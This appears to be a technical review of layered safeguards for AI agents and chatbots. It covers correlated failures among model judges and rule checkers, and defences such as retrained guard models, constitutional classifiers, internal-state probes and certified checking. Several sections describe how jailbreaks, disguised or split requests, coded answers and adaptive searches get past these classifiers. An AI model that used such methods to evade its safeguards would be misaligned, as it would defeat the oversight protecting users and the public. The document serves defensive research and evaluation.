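Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two validators. For each attack, let M₁ be 1 if the first validator misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ the same way for the second validator. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both miss, so its average over all attacks is the joint miss rate, J.

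The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is J − p₁p₂, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The error correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging that definition gives

J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Multiplying the two miss rates to get the joint miss rate assumes that φ is 0. If φ is positive, the joint miss rate is higher than the product.

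In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), two model judges, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, checked 560 agent actions that a validator should block. Each missed 59 of them, or 10.5%.

| | Opus misses | Opus catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku misses | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Haiku catches | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

If the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 0.105 × 0.105, or 1.1%, which is about six actions. The judges actually missed 29 together, or 5.2%. The correlation is therefore

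φ = (0.0518 − 0.0111) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) ≈ 0.43.

The second judge is still useful because it stops half of the dangerous actions that the first judge misses. But a builder who multiplied the two miss rates would have expected it to stop about nine tenths of them.

A low φ can be misleading when two validators have very different miss rates. If one misses 53% of attacks and the other misses 10%, φ can't rise above about 0.31, even if the weaker validator misses everything that the stronger one misses. A correlation of 0.31 might look modest, but in that case the weaker validator catches none of the attacks that the stronger one misses.

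### Equivalent layers

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the same result. Let g be the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two validators is √(p₁p₂). Then

n = ln J / ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.1054 and n is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054, or about 1.3. The value of n would be 2 for two independent validators with the same miss rates, and 1 for a pair that always missed the same attacks.

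The minimum n is higher than 1 when the miss rates differ. Suppose a judge misses 10.5% of attacks and a crude word list misses 85.7%, and the list catches nothing that the judge misses. The joint miss rate is then 10.5%, g is 0.30, and n is 1.87. The pair appears to be worth nearly two layers even though the list adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum, called the floor, beside each result, and readers should look at how far n rises above it.

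### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang tested 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and the rest "warn". The pattern matcher used the default 174 rules from AgentTrust, Yang's system for checking agents' actions. The four judges were three Claude models and a model recorded as GPT-5.5. Each judge read the text of an action and answered allow, warn, block or review, where "review" sends the action to a person. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the validators.

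The table counts "review" as a miss, which Yang calls the strict count.

| Combination | Actions missed by every layer, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

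If the four judges' misses were independent, the expected number of actions missed by all four would be less than one out of 560. The actual number was 19. The median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.014 for the rules paired with a judge.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Kim and colleagues also found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

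The contrast between rules and judges also held when the model versions changed. In the main test, the Sonnet judge missed 17.0% of the actions, not counting reviews as misses. When Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet, it missed only 3.8% but raised many more false alarms. In the repeat, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18, almost the same as in the main test.

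A builder may not know which model version produced the verdicts. Yang requested one version of Opus for 112 batches of actions, but the provider used an older version for 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each reply.

### What another layer adds

A validator's own miss rate poorly predicted how useful it was alongside others. Yang took each possible group of three judges, added another validator, and counted how many actions the new validator caught that all three judges had missed. The table shows totals across all four groups, so the same action can count more than once.

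| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Joint misses it caught |
|---|---|---|
| 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| 174 rules and extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge had similar miss rates, but the rules caught almost four times as many of the actions that the other judges had missed. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught no further joint misses. All four judges had already caught almost all the actions that the extra rules newly caught. This shows that a vendor can improve a validator's published score without improving the system that a customer builds with it, though one set of extra rules doesn't show that better rules are always redundant.

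### How far the result extends

The rules did far worse on unfamiliar material. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections, one that developers had used to tune them and another that had led to some corrections. In a third collection, which covered subjects such as cloud identities and software supply chains, they missed 52.9%. Even if the rules' misses are independent of a judge's, the rules would still let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses on material like this.

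All three collections came from Yang's own project. Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky commands from another team's benchmark, and every validator missed most of them. On this benchmark, the rules paired with one judge scored a little under halfway between the floor and independence, compared with 86% of the way or more in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 11% to 19% of the way. Pairing a judge with the rules was still better than pairing it with another judge, but by a much smaller margin than in the main test.

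Even in the main test, Yang did not establish that the rules and judges fail independently. A correlation near zero may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. Yang therefore set a stricter requirement using the odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules miss it by the odds when the rules catch it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. To pass, a pair's 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02 because only two actions got past both when reviews counted as catches.

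Two validators that work well together miss few of the same inputs, so the counts are usually small. The rules and Opus both missed 7 of the 560 actions by the same count, or 1.25%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Showing that a pair misses fewer than one attack in a hundred takes a much larger test than comparing two individual validators.

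### When "send to a person" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other judges returned it for 2 to 17. A "review" catches a dangerous action only if a person then examines the action and stops it. It has no effect if nobody is available or the application continues anyway. Yang calculated every result twice, counting "review" first as a catch and then as a miss, and lists five conclusions that reversed.

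| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Joint misses it caught when added to the Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with each Claude judge | 1.40, 1.40 and 1.57 | 1.34, 1.34 and 1.44 |

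"Reversed" is a strong word for some of these changes. For example, GPT-5.5's misses correlate with those of the other judges whether reviews count as catches or as misses. But the choice would affect what a builder buys. GPT-5.5 seems far better than Opus, which misses 10.5%, when reviews count as catches, but the two are nearly level, at 9.8% and 10.9%, when reviews count as misses.

Most companies will fall somewhere between the two counts, because human reviewers also make mistakes. GPT-5.5 allowed 8 of the dangerous actions outright. If reviewers stop 80% of the 47 it sends them, about 9 more get through, for an overall miss rate of about 3%. A bank could estimate its own figure by adding known test cases to the review queue and recording how many its staff approve.

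### Hard cases and independently built systems

Two systems can fail together even if neither influences the other. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved this for programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Engineers use such programs in some aircraft and railway systems, hoping that a mistake in one will not appear in the others. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the argument, which depends on some inputs being harder than others.

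Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written for the job fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both programs fail on that particular input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

When some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, which is the joint rate expected if they failed independently. The product leaves out the variance in failure probability across inputs, which adds to the joint rate.

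A similar calculation can nearly reproduce the figures for Yang's two judges. Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and each judge misses 4% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each judge misses 70% of them. Suppose the judges' misses are also independent within each group.

- Each judge's miss rate is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 10.6%.
- The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.70² = 5.0%.

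Yang's figures of 10.5% and 5.2% could arise just because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise, even if the judges share no training or base model.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to teams that use different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for the other. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative. When it is, the teams' programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

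Suppose the hard 10% for the pattern matcher and the hard 10% for the judge are different attacks, and each validator misses 70% of its own hard attacks and 4% of everything else. Each still has a miss rate of 10.6%, but the joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.70, or about 0.7%. Independent validators with the same miss rates would have a joint miss rate of 1.1%, so this pair does better. This may explain Yang's results with rules, since an action with a disguised purpose may get past a judge but still contain a command on the list.

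The best-known test of independence in software is an experiment from the 1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threat. Working separately, the students wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

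Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently, and in some tests eight programs failed on the same input. With such low failure rates, eight independent failures on one input would be practically impossible. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

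Diversity still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems in which three of these programs voted were, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs, so an average over many combinations doesn't tell a builder how well a particular one will work.

Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' joint failure came from hard cases. Yang measured each action's difficulty by the share of validators, excluding the two being compared, that got it wrong. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the joint misses beyond the number expected if the judges erred independently, depending on which other validators Yang included and whether reviews counted as misses. Yang concludes that the data can't determine this share, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared flaw in the judges.

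### Measuring joint failure under attack

Yang's actions stayed the same for every validator, but an adaptive attacker can write a different prompt for each one, which makes it less clear what "missing the same inputs" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it describes |
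|---|---|---|
| Request-level overlap | Attack each safeguard separately, using the same list of harmful requests | Whether the same requests can succeed against both |
| Prompt-level overlap | Send identical prompts through each safeguard | Whether both fail on one input, as in the joint miss formula |
| Whole-system success | Attack all the safeguards together | What the deployed system lets through |

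Suppose an attacker wants advice on laundering money. The attacker gets past a pattern matcher by avoiding the forbidden words, and gets past a guard model with an innocent-looking story that contains them. The request succeeds against each safeguard separately, so the request-level overlap is complete. But the pattern matcher stops the story and the guard model stops the reworded request, so neither prompt gets past both. An evaluation would have to test the whole system to learn whether an attacker can find a third prompt that does.

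Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B:

- an eight-billion-parameter guard model
- two filters that look for unusual text, one using the generator's own word probabilities
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the generator's internal states
- an added instruction that encourages the generator to refuse
- a program that alters several copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority, either refusals or compliant answers

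The main attack was an automated search conducted with knowledge of which safeguard was in place. The researchers ran it three times against each safeguard with 100 harmful requests and counted a success only if the generator gave a harmful answer. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

### A baseline with no safeguards

With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. It involved random choices, so separate runs did not succeed on exactly the same requests, but their results had an average correlation of 0.62. This correlation reflects which requests the attack could make Vicuna answer. It can't come from a weakness shared by two safeguards, because no safeguards were in place.

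Alotaibi and Ahmed used a correlation of 0.62 as the baseline that a pair of safeguards would have to exceed. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline by at most 0.026, which kept them within the range of the three comparisons that produced it (0.564 to 0.658). No pair could be distinguished from two runs of the attack with no defence.

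Request difficulty also explained most of the correlation. Controlling for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard reduced the average correlation among the same 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama 2, the drop was 34%. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests to that model, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, so comparing the pairs with the baseline was uninformative.

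The safeguards' results were strongly correlated, so this doesn't mean that the safeguards were independent. But the experiment couldn't show that the correlation came from anything they shared beyond the requests and the generator.

### Safeguards that did nothing

Correlations in the prompt-level results can be misleading. When the researchers sent 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, the filter based on word probabilities and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt. With either safeguard, the user received the answer from the generator, Vicuna, every time, so the correlation compared Vicuna's answers with themselves and does not show a shared weakness.

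If the researchers had recorded only whether each safeguard blocked the prompt, φ would have been undefined, because a safeguard that never blocks anything has no variation to correlate. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended generator in any such test. A safeguard whose results match the generator's adds no protection against those prompts.

The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The program that compares altered copies cut the rate only to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. The guard model's results correlated only weakly with those of the other safeguards (0.014 to 0.110), mostly because it failed so rarely that there were few failures to compare.

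The guard model's success did not carry over to another attack. In this second attack, a language model rewrote the requests, making about a thirtieth as many attempts as the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attacks failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model appears to have stopped few that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard model. In the main attack, searches against a safeguard started from prompts produced by the search with no safeguard, and the second attack may have had the same advantage.

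### Attacking the whole system

Attacks on combined safeguards succeeded more often than separate tests of each safeguard would predict. The prediction assumes that a request defeats the whole system only if it defeated every safeguard in its own test. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the predicted success rate is 47%, but the rate was 57% when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all six together. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and the success rates were 7 to 9 percentage points higher than predicted.

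Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between safeguards. The joint miss formula suggests that, for the pairs, chance in the search could be enough. Two runs with no safeguard each succeed 74% of the time and have a correlation of 0.62. The share of requests on which both succeed is therefore

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

Two safeguards that did nothing would thus appear to reduce attack success from 74% to 67%, only because each search sometimes fails by bad luck. An attack on the real pair would still succeed 74% of the time. Whatever causes the gap, combining the results of separate attacks makes a system look safer than it is.

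None of the four pairs had a lower attack success rate than its better member alone. The six safeguards together had a rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. With the guard model added, the rate was 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small for the test to confirm.

Interactions between safeguards clearly affected harmless prompts. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The researchers had not searched for these prompts, so a lucky search can't explain the difference. One safeguard changes the generator's instructions and another changes the prompt, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

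When safeguards wrongly refuse the same harmless prompts, fewer prompts are refused overall. Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 received at least one refusal, but 81 would have if the safeguards had refused independently. A builder would therefore like layers to make the same mistakes on harmless text and different mistakes on attacks, and checking for this requires testing both kinds of text.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

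Yang found a large difference between pairs of judges and pairs that include rules, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that stood out from the baseline. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

Yang compared verdicts on identical actions, without using a generator's answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparison with the baseline used separate prompts for each safeguard, and an attack succeeded only if Vicuna complied. Vicuna's behaviour therefore affected every result, and it largely determined the results where a safeguard blocked little. That would hide the kind of difference between pairs that Yang found.

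The second study also had no working equivalent of Yang's rules. The closest candidate, a filter that looks for unusual tokens without using a model, blocked none of the 100 main attack prompts in an initial check. The study therefore can't show whether an effective pattern matcher would miss different attacks than a guard model would.

Yang says that the correlations between judges reproduce the range of 0.30 to 0.75 in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. That agreement means little because Alotaibi and Ahmed had measured request-level overlap but described it as failure on the same inputs, as they explain in the revised version. They also found that some of the searches in the earlier version were not independent of each other.

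Both studies found that the difficulty of the inputs accounts for a substantial share of joint failures, that this share changes with the method or the generator, and that the remaining joint failures don't prove a shared flaw. An attack that gets past two judges does the same damage whether it succeeds because it is hard to detect or because the judges share a base model. But a judge with a different base model may help with a shared flaw, whereas a hard case may need a check that uses other information, such as the bank's list of saved accounts.

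Yang's figures for rules and judges also don't measure protection against an adaptive attacker, who needs only one attack that works. The rules and Opus together allowed 7 of the 560 dangerous actions, and anyone who found one of the seven could use it repeatedly. To find out how much the low correlation helps under attack, researchers would have to let an adaptive attacker target an effective rule layer and a judge together, then run the successful inputs through each layer separately, which neither study did.

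## Making validators harder to fool

An adaptive attacker needs only one input that works, so developers try to make such inputs rarer and harder to find. They can retrain a validator on attacks, give it more information, or run it on several versions of the same text. Each measure has a drawback, usually more computing time or more false alarms. Wang and colleagues recommend jointly measuring attack success, delay and memory use, and the effect on harmless requests, because a guardrail can do well on one by doing worse on the others.

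### Retraining a guard model on attacks

The most direct remedy for a known weakness is to add examples of it to the training data. Kanwat (2026) showed in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that extra text can lead a guard model to grade the wrong part of its input. Kanwat then retrained Shieldstral 3B, an open guard model, to resist this.

Kanwat generated the training attacks, so it was clear where the harmful request ended and the extra text began. An unchanged copy of the guard model scored each part separately and then scored the whole. The new model learned to give the whole text the highest of these scores:

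target = max(score of the whole text, highest score of any part).

Suppose the unchanged copy scores the harmful request at 0.97, the extra text at 0.02 and the two together at 0.05. The original guard model would let the combined text through, but the new model's target is 0.97. The formula includes the score of the whole text because some texts are harmful only when combined.

Kanwat tested two retrained versions of the guard model on families of attack left out of their training. The attacks succeeded 75.0% of the time against the original model, but only 0.8% and 1.6% of the time against the retrained versions. These rates cover only the harmful texts that the guard model catches when they are undisguised, which is about 47% of the total. Retraining barely changed that share because the retrained versions were trained on the original's scores. Under these attacks, the original model would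 stop roughly 12% of all harmful texts and the retrained versions roughly 46%.

Kanwat also tried ordinary adversarial training, which uses the correct label for each example instead of the old model's scores. This raised the share of harmful texts caught to about 84%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from about 6% to between 13% and 15%. When harmful text was added to a harmless original, this version flagged fewer than 9% of the resulting texts, apparently because it had learned to ignore the added part. The version trained on the highest score flagged at least 95% of these texts.

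The method worked better on some models than on others. On a small version of Llama Guard 3, it cut attack success from 82.0% to 2.5%. But the model then flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that had harmless additions of the same kind, up from 2.4%, and Kanwat doesn't know why.

An adaptive search was far more successful than the fixed attacks. It used the guard model's score to choose each new attempt, with up to 300 attempts per text, and got past a retrained model on 47 of 50 texts. In 34 of the 47, the search put the extra text in a position that fewer than 2% of the training attacks had used. In 26, it could also succeed with ordinary harmless text without the attack's special structure, so about half of the remaining weakness did not depend on that structure.

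Kanwat also tried marking the start and end of the untrusted text with reserved tokens that the text can't contain. The markers alone made no useful difference, because the model had not learned what they meant. With retraining, they reduced the search's successes from 47 to 34, although this compares only one training run of each kind.

### Adding new attacks to a collection

Retraining takes time, and new jailbreaks appear constantly. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a collection of known attacks instead of retraining. Its input check compares each prompt with the three most similar attacks in the collection, then with summaries of attack methods from research papers. Its output check compares the answer with examples of harmful answers. If the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to the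 collection.

When the collection started empty, the detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts on average. With full collections, the system detected 94% of attacks on one generator, while Llama Guard 4 detected 72%. The system caught every example of two well-known templates, but only 70% to 77% of prompts from PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. Rewritten prompts have less in common with anything in the collection.

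Through this feedback, the input check can learn only about attacks that the output check catches. An attack that gets past both never enters the collection, so it works just as well the next time. The system also gathers prompts from public sources automatically, so someone could plant harmless prompts there to cause false alarms.

### Generating training data from a written policy

A collection of past attacks has no examples on subjects that nobody has attacked yet, but developers can fill these gaps by generating examples from a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic did this to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

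The policy, which the developers call a constitution, lists content to allow and content to block. The chemical weapons version allows high-school chemistry and blocks purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. The developers then use programs to translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless text from other sources.

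One defence uses two classifiers, one trained on prompts and the other on answers. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so the application can stop an answer partway through. The user still receives everything before that point, which may matter if the harmful part is short.

Anthropic's summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the inconvenience to a chemistry student. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

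### Paying people to break the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also invited people to attack an earlier prototype, a practice known as red-teaming, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers accepted answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

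However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. The later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, was a different system, so the results don't show that one system had both the prototype's robustness and the later version's low refusal rate. One apparently successful attack relied on a fault in the surrounding application, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

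In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It helped the attackers that an automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough and that Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

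Testing for universal jailbreaks suits dangers such as weapons, where a person without expertise would need many correct answers. It is less useful to a bank, which may suffer if its assistant gives even one customer instructions for laundering money. Classifiers can miss many individual requests even when the test finds no universal jailbreak.

### Checking the answer together with the question

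In later tests, Anthropic found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces that the input classifier failed to connect. They could also get an answer in coded language that an output classifier could not interpret without the question.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer in the context of the conversation. It needed more compute because a larger model now had to process the answers. To use it less often, the researchers first put a smaller classifier in front of it, then replaced the smaller classifier with one that uses the generator's internal states.

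The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets more than five of eight forbidden answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 queries | 150% | 0.038% |
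| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 queries | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal states, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 queries | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier. If the first design adds about 24% to the computing power the generator itself uses, as the 2025 version did, the last one adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The final system also refuses slightly more real traffic than the two designs in the middle of the table.

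The figures suggest that the final design is more robust than the first, but they don't establish by how much. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four high-risk attacks on average. If the queries were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the rewards and questions between tests.

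Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but according to a footnote, experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak, though experts with similar tools might find one.

### Using the generator's internal states

As a generator processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The generator already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a generator with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly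 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is more complicated, because each label applies to a whole conversation but the probe has to score every token as it appears. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentence and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score before the harmful part was barely penalised. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd token from raising an alarm.

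In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two results:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Each z is a probability p converted to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.2, their log odds are 2.20 and −1.39. The combined value is 0.58, or a probability of about 0.64. The system refuses fewer than 1% of the conversations that the probe sends on, so the probe can flag many doubtful cases without annoying users.

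A probe may also narrow the gap between a validator and a generator that understands more. If the generator decodes a disguised request, its internal states may contain the decoded meaning, which the probe can use without decoding the request itself. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites an earlier finding that probes defend against ciphers better than language models do. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the larger classifier should miss the same attack less often.

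Access to internal states doesn't guarantee any of this. One of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked none of 800 attack prompts. The probe from Cunningham and colleagues flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A company that rents its generator usually can't read the internal states, so only the provider can offer a probe.

### Certified checking

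All these results come from tests, and a test can't rule out an attack that nobody tried. Certified checking offers a guarantee against a limited set of changes to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. Its simplest version protects against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt.

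The program makes d shortened copies of the text by removing the last token for the first copy, the last two for the second, and so on. It runs an ordinary safety classifier on the full text and every copy, and flags the text if the classifier flags any of them.

Suppose the classifier flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds seven tokens that hide the harm. If d is at least seven, one of the copies is exactly P, and the classifier flags it. This holds for any seven tokens, even if the attacker chose them with full knowledge of the classifier. If the four added tokens in Bassani and Sanchez's most severe test all came at the end, five checks per prompt would undo the attack.

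The guarantee covers only prompts that the classifier catches in their original form. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of harmful items in Hu's test, so erase-and-check would guarantee nothing for those items. The guarantee also doesn't cover reworded requests, because none of the copies is then a prompt that the classifier is known to flag. Many jailbreak templates fall outside it too, because they are far longer than 20 tokens or put text before the request as well as after it.

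Checking more copies also causes more false alarms. With d = 20 there are 21 checks. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. The true figure will probably be lower because the copies share most of their text, so their errors will overlap. Shortening a harmless request can also make it look harmful, as when "Explain how to pick a lock-screen wallpaper" loses its ending and becomes "Explain how to pick a lock".

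Kumar and colleagues also describe versions of certified checking for text added elsewhere, but these need many more checks. For a text of 100 tokens, covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 1,811 checks. Covering 20 tokens scattered anywhere takes more than 10²⁰, too many for any computer to finish. Certified checking is therefore practical only for short additions in a known position.

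### Combining small classifiers

Developers can also combine several small classifiers into an ensemble. The rule for combining them matters as much as their number. Suppose three classifiers each miss 20% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent.

| The ensemble flags a text if | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
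| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring two votes improves both error rates, but the gain will be smaller if the classifiers learned from similar data, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of three small networks, each with about 15 million parameters, and flags a text as an attack when the average reaches 0.65. One of the networks flags texts sparingly, and another flags them readily. Averaging can hide strong evidence from one network. For example, scores of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.40 average 0.643, so the text gets through despite the score of 0.98.

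The ensemble had an F1 score of 0.92 on 50 test items, compared with 0.87 and 0.81 for two of its members. A language model wrote those items, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that some may resemble the training data and that 50 items are too few for firm conclusions. On 200 items from a public benchmark, the ensemble ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 74.7% of the time, and larger general-purpose models did better. The cautious network alone had an F1 score of 0.667 on the same benchmark. A program that flagged every request would get the same score, because half of the requests are harmful.

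The ensemble's main advantage is its speed, about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Its development shows the value of varied training data. When the developers removed datasets whose licences didn't allow commercial use, the F1 score of one version fell by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023.

### Over-blocking

Many of these measures can make a validator block harmless text that resembles an attack, a problem researchers call over-blocking or over-defence. For example, a detector trained on attacks containing the word "ignore" may flag "Can I ignore this letter from the bank?"

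PIGuard's developers designed it to reduce this problem. They first released it as InjecGuard, together with NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in planted instructions. Existing detectors did little better than chance on NotInject. To find the words that caused false alarms, the developers ran a trained detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. They then generated harmless sentences containing the tokens it flagged and retrained the detector with those sentences included.

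This corrects for suspicious words, but harmless text can resemble an attack in other ways. PIGuard, for example, raised many false alarms on routine tool results and on harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. Neves and colleagues, reporting second-hand, list InjecGuard among detectors whose accuracy on harmless prompts can fall to between 5% and 35%. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether the harmless training examples resemble the text the detector will process in use.

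Kanwat found that training on harmless examples produced fewer false alarms than a simple ban. A rule that blocked any text with the structure used in the attack flagged 54.8% of harmless forms, chat logs and similar documents. The retrained model, which had been trained on harmless documents from the same templates, flagged 5.0%. Sharma and colleagues likewise consider a list of permitted content essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

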